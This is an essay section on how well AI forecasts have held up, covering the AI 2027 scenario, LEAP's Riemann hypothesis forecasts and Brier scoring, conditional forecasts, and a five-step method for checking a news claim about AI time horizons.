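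Some forecasters have expected AI to advance faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, described an AI takeoff within a few years. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users discussing *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario had projected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench for that month, when the best was about 75. The best score was still below 85 at the end of the year. One of the scenario's curves also had AI completing four-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, and the record was 1.5 hours in April 2026. Yet in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters moved their dates earlier again after new test results. One of them had expected that by late 2029 a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, and moved that date to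 mid-2028.

Informed forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests, and the most cautious were furthest off. Leaders of AI companies and writers of the boldest scenarios have sometimes overestimated progress, especially how soon the technology would change ordinary life. The public expects less than the experts do, so its forecasts of what AI can do are probably too low.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the small print

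The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem, so its proof in November 2026 looks like a simple test of LEAP's forecasts. In late summer 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the problems by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Around November 2025, a group of 21 people on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059.

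The Metaculus date was wrong by 33 years, but LEAP's forecast for 2027 will almost certainly count as good. LEAP treats a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute agrees. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. Even if the institute counted Levent Alpöge's release as publication, it could not recognize the proof before 20 November 2028. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the result probably could not have been achieved without AI.

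A forecast of 10 percent gets a very different Brier score depending on the rule:

| Question | Outcome | Score for a 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Clay Institute recognize a solution by the end of 2027? | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Does AI help find a correct proof by the end of 2027? | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP, had noticed the two-year rule and gave 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030. Others gave low probabilities because they thought AI couldn't do such mathematics. A report that "experts gave AI a 10 percent chance" mixes these reasons, and nobody can tell from the median how many experts had underestimated AI.

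The 2030 forecast could turn out right or wrong. The Lean community blog certified the proof within a day, but mathematicians usually publish arguments that people can read. Rubinstein, who ran his own checks on the code, has written a 265-page guide to the proof, but his 22 November draft still relied on the Lean code for its central inequality. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier, came more than seven years after the solution.

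### Why nobody can score extinction forecasts

If humanity survives until 2100, the tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI, 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, will both look fine. Telling them apart would take something like a hundred independent worlds. If the experts were right, the chance that all hundred survived would be about 5 percent, and if the superforecasters were right, about 68 percent:

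0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 and 0.9962¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68

Researchers can instead score forecasters on whether they correctly predict events that would precede a catastrophe, each with a set date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. The 2022 tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent. But forecasters who score well on such questions may not be better at forecasting extinction, since the institute has so far found no link in its data between those scores and extinction forecasts.

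Conditional forecasts help with this gap, because they state in advance how much a milestone should change someone's mind. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed, squeezing six years of advances into two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the medians as 20 percent for experts and 8 percent for superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18 percent if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts had started above it. Their answers imply a likelihood ratio for the milestone:

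(0.18 ÷ 0.82) ÷ (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 2.5

If AI reaches the milestone, outsiders can see whether the superforecasters change their estimates as they said they would. The sample is tiny, but the method would work for larger groups and for questions about danger.

### Weighing one claim

In early May 2026, according to the website gentic.news, the best superforecasters predicted that AI's time horizon at 80 percent reliability would reach three to four hours by the end of the year. The site said Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached that level by late May, so the gap between expert judgment and reality had "collapsed to roughly three weeks".

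1. Find the origin. The website credits a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. The forecast itself comes from LEAP's eighth round, and the measurement from METR.

2. Restore the qualifiers. Superforecasters had a median of 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3, so the "best" forecasters were hardly different from anyone else. Mythos measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is within the range but below the superforecasters' median. METR published that result on 8 May, not in late May. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, so some participants could have seen the answer first. The 80 percent threshold matters too. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at that threshold but 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent.

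3. Count the independent sources. There is one survey and one measurement, however many sites repeat them. The agreement between the three groups adds little, since LEAP gives participants the same background information.

4. Check the date. METR has since changed its tasks, partly because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the earlier set. The claim describes May 2026 and may say little about the newest models.

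5. Update by a stated likelihood ratio. The reader first has to decide what the claim is evidence for.

Suppose the question is whether LEAP's forecasts of AI's software skills are too low. Counted in doublings, the record had covered 86 percent of the growth that superforecasters expected by the end of the year:

log(3.1 ÷ 1.5) ÷ log(3.5 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.86

That happened in the first 18 of 255 days. Such a start would be surprising if the forecasts were about right, but AI improves in jumps when companies release new models, and a quiet period may follow an early jump. The reader might judge such a start 45 percent likely if the forecasts are too low and 15 percent likely if they are about right. That gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise someone's confidence that the forecasts are too low from 50 percent to 75 percent.

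The website's version suggests stronger evidence because in it the best forecasters' prediction had already come true. A reader who gave it a ratio of 10 would go to 91 percent, and one who read the claim on two sites and multiplied by 3 each time would go to 90 percent. These ratios are rough judgments, but stating them lets another person object to a particular number.

The same evidence should have a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 when the question is whether AI will cause human extinction. Faster progress on software may affect the danger, but it would also be likely in many futures where nothing terrible happens.

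### Who has time to check

Few people will compare four documents before believing a short news item. If the five steps take 20 minutes, an article's 50,000 readers would together need nearly 17,000 hours to repeat a check its writer could have done once. A busy reader can leave her estimate almost unchanged until a claim matters for a decision. That is a reasonable defence against distortion, but AI changes quickly, so her estimate will also become out of date.

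Thais objects that exaggerated marketing leaves customers, regulators and outside researchers to check the claims, though they often lack the skills or access to do so. Laboratories could take on some of this work by putting the model, date, number of tries and comparison group in the same sentence or image as the score. The health studies suggest that journalists would often pass these details on. Companies may prefer a more impressive version that omits them, so outside evaluators and journals may have to require them.

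Journalists could link to the original document instead of another article and say whether anyone had independently checked the result. For a forecast, they should also give the rule for deciding whether it came true. Mayland describes part of a forecaster's job as being a "bullshit filter", and an editor who asks where a number came from does the same for thousands of readers.

Legislative committees can ask questions that readers can't. They could require witnesses to submit the source and method for every figure, and print both beside the figure in the official record. If Bernie Sanders's staff had titled their table "ChatGPT's estimates of jobs replaced", people quoting it would have found the method harder to leave out.
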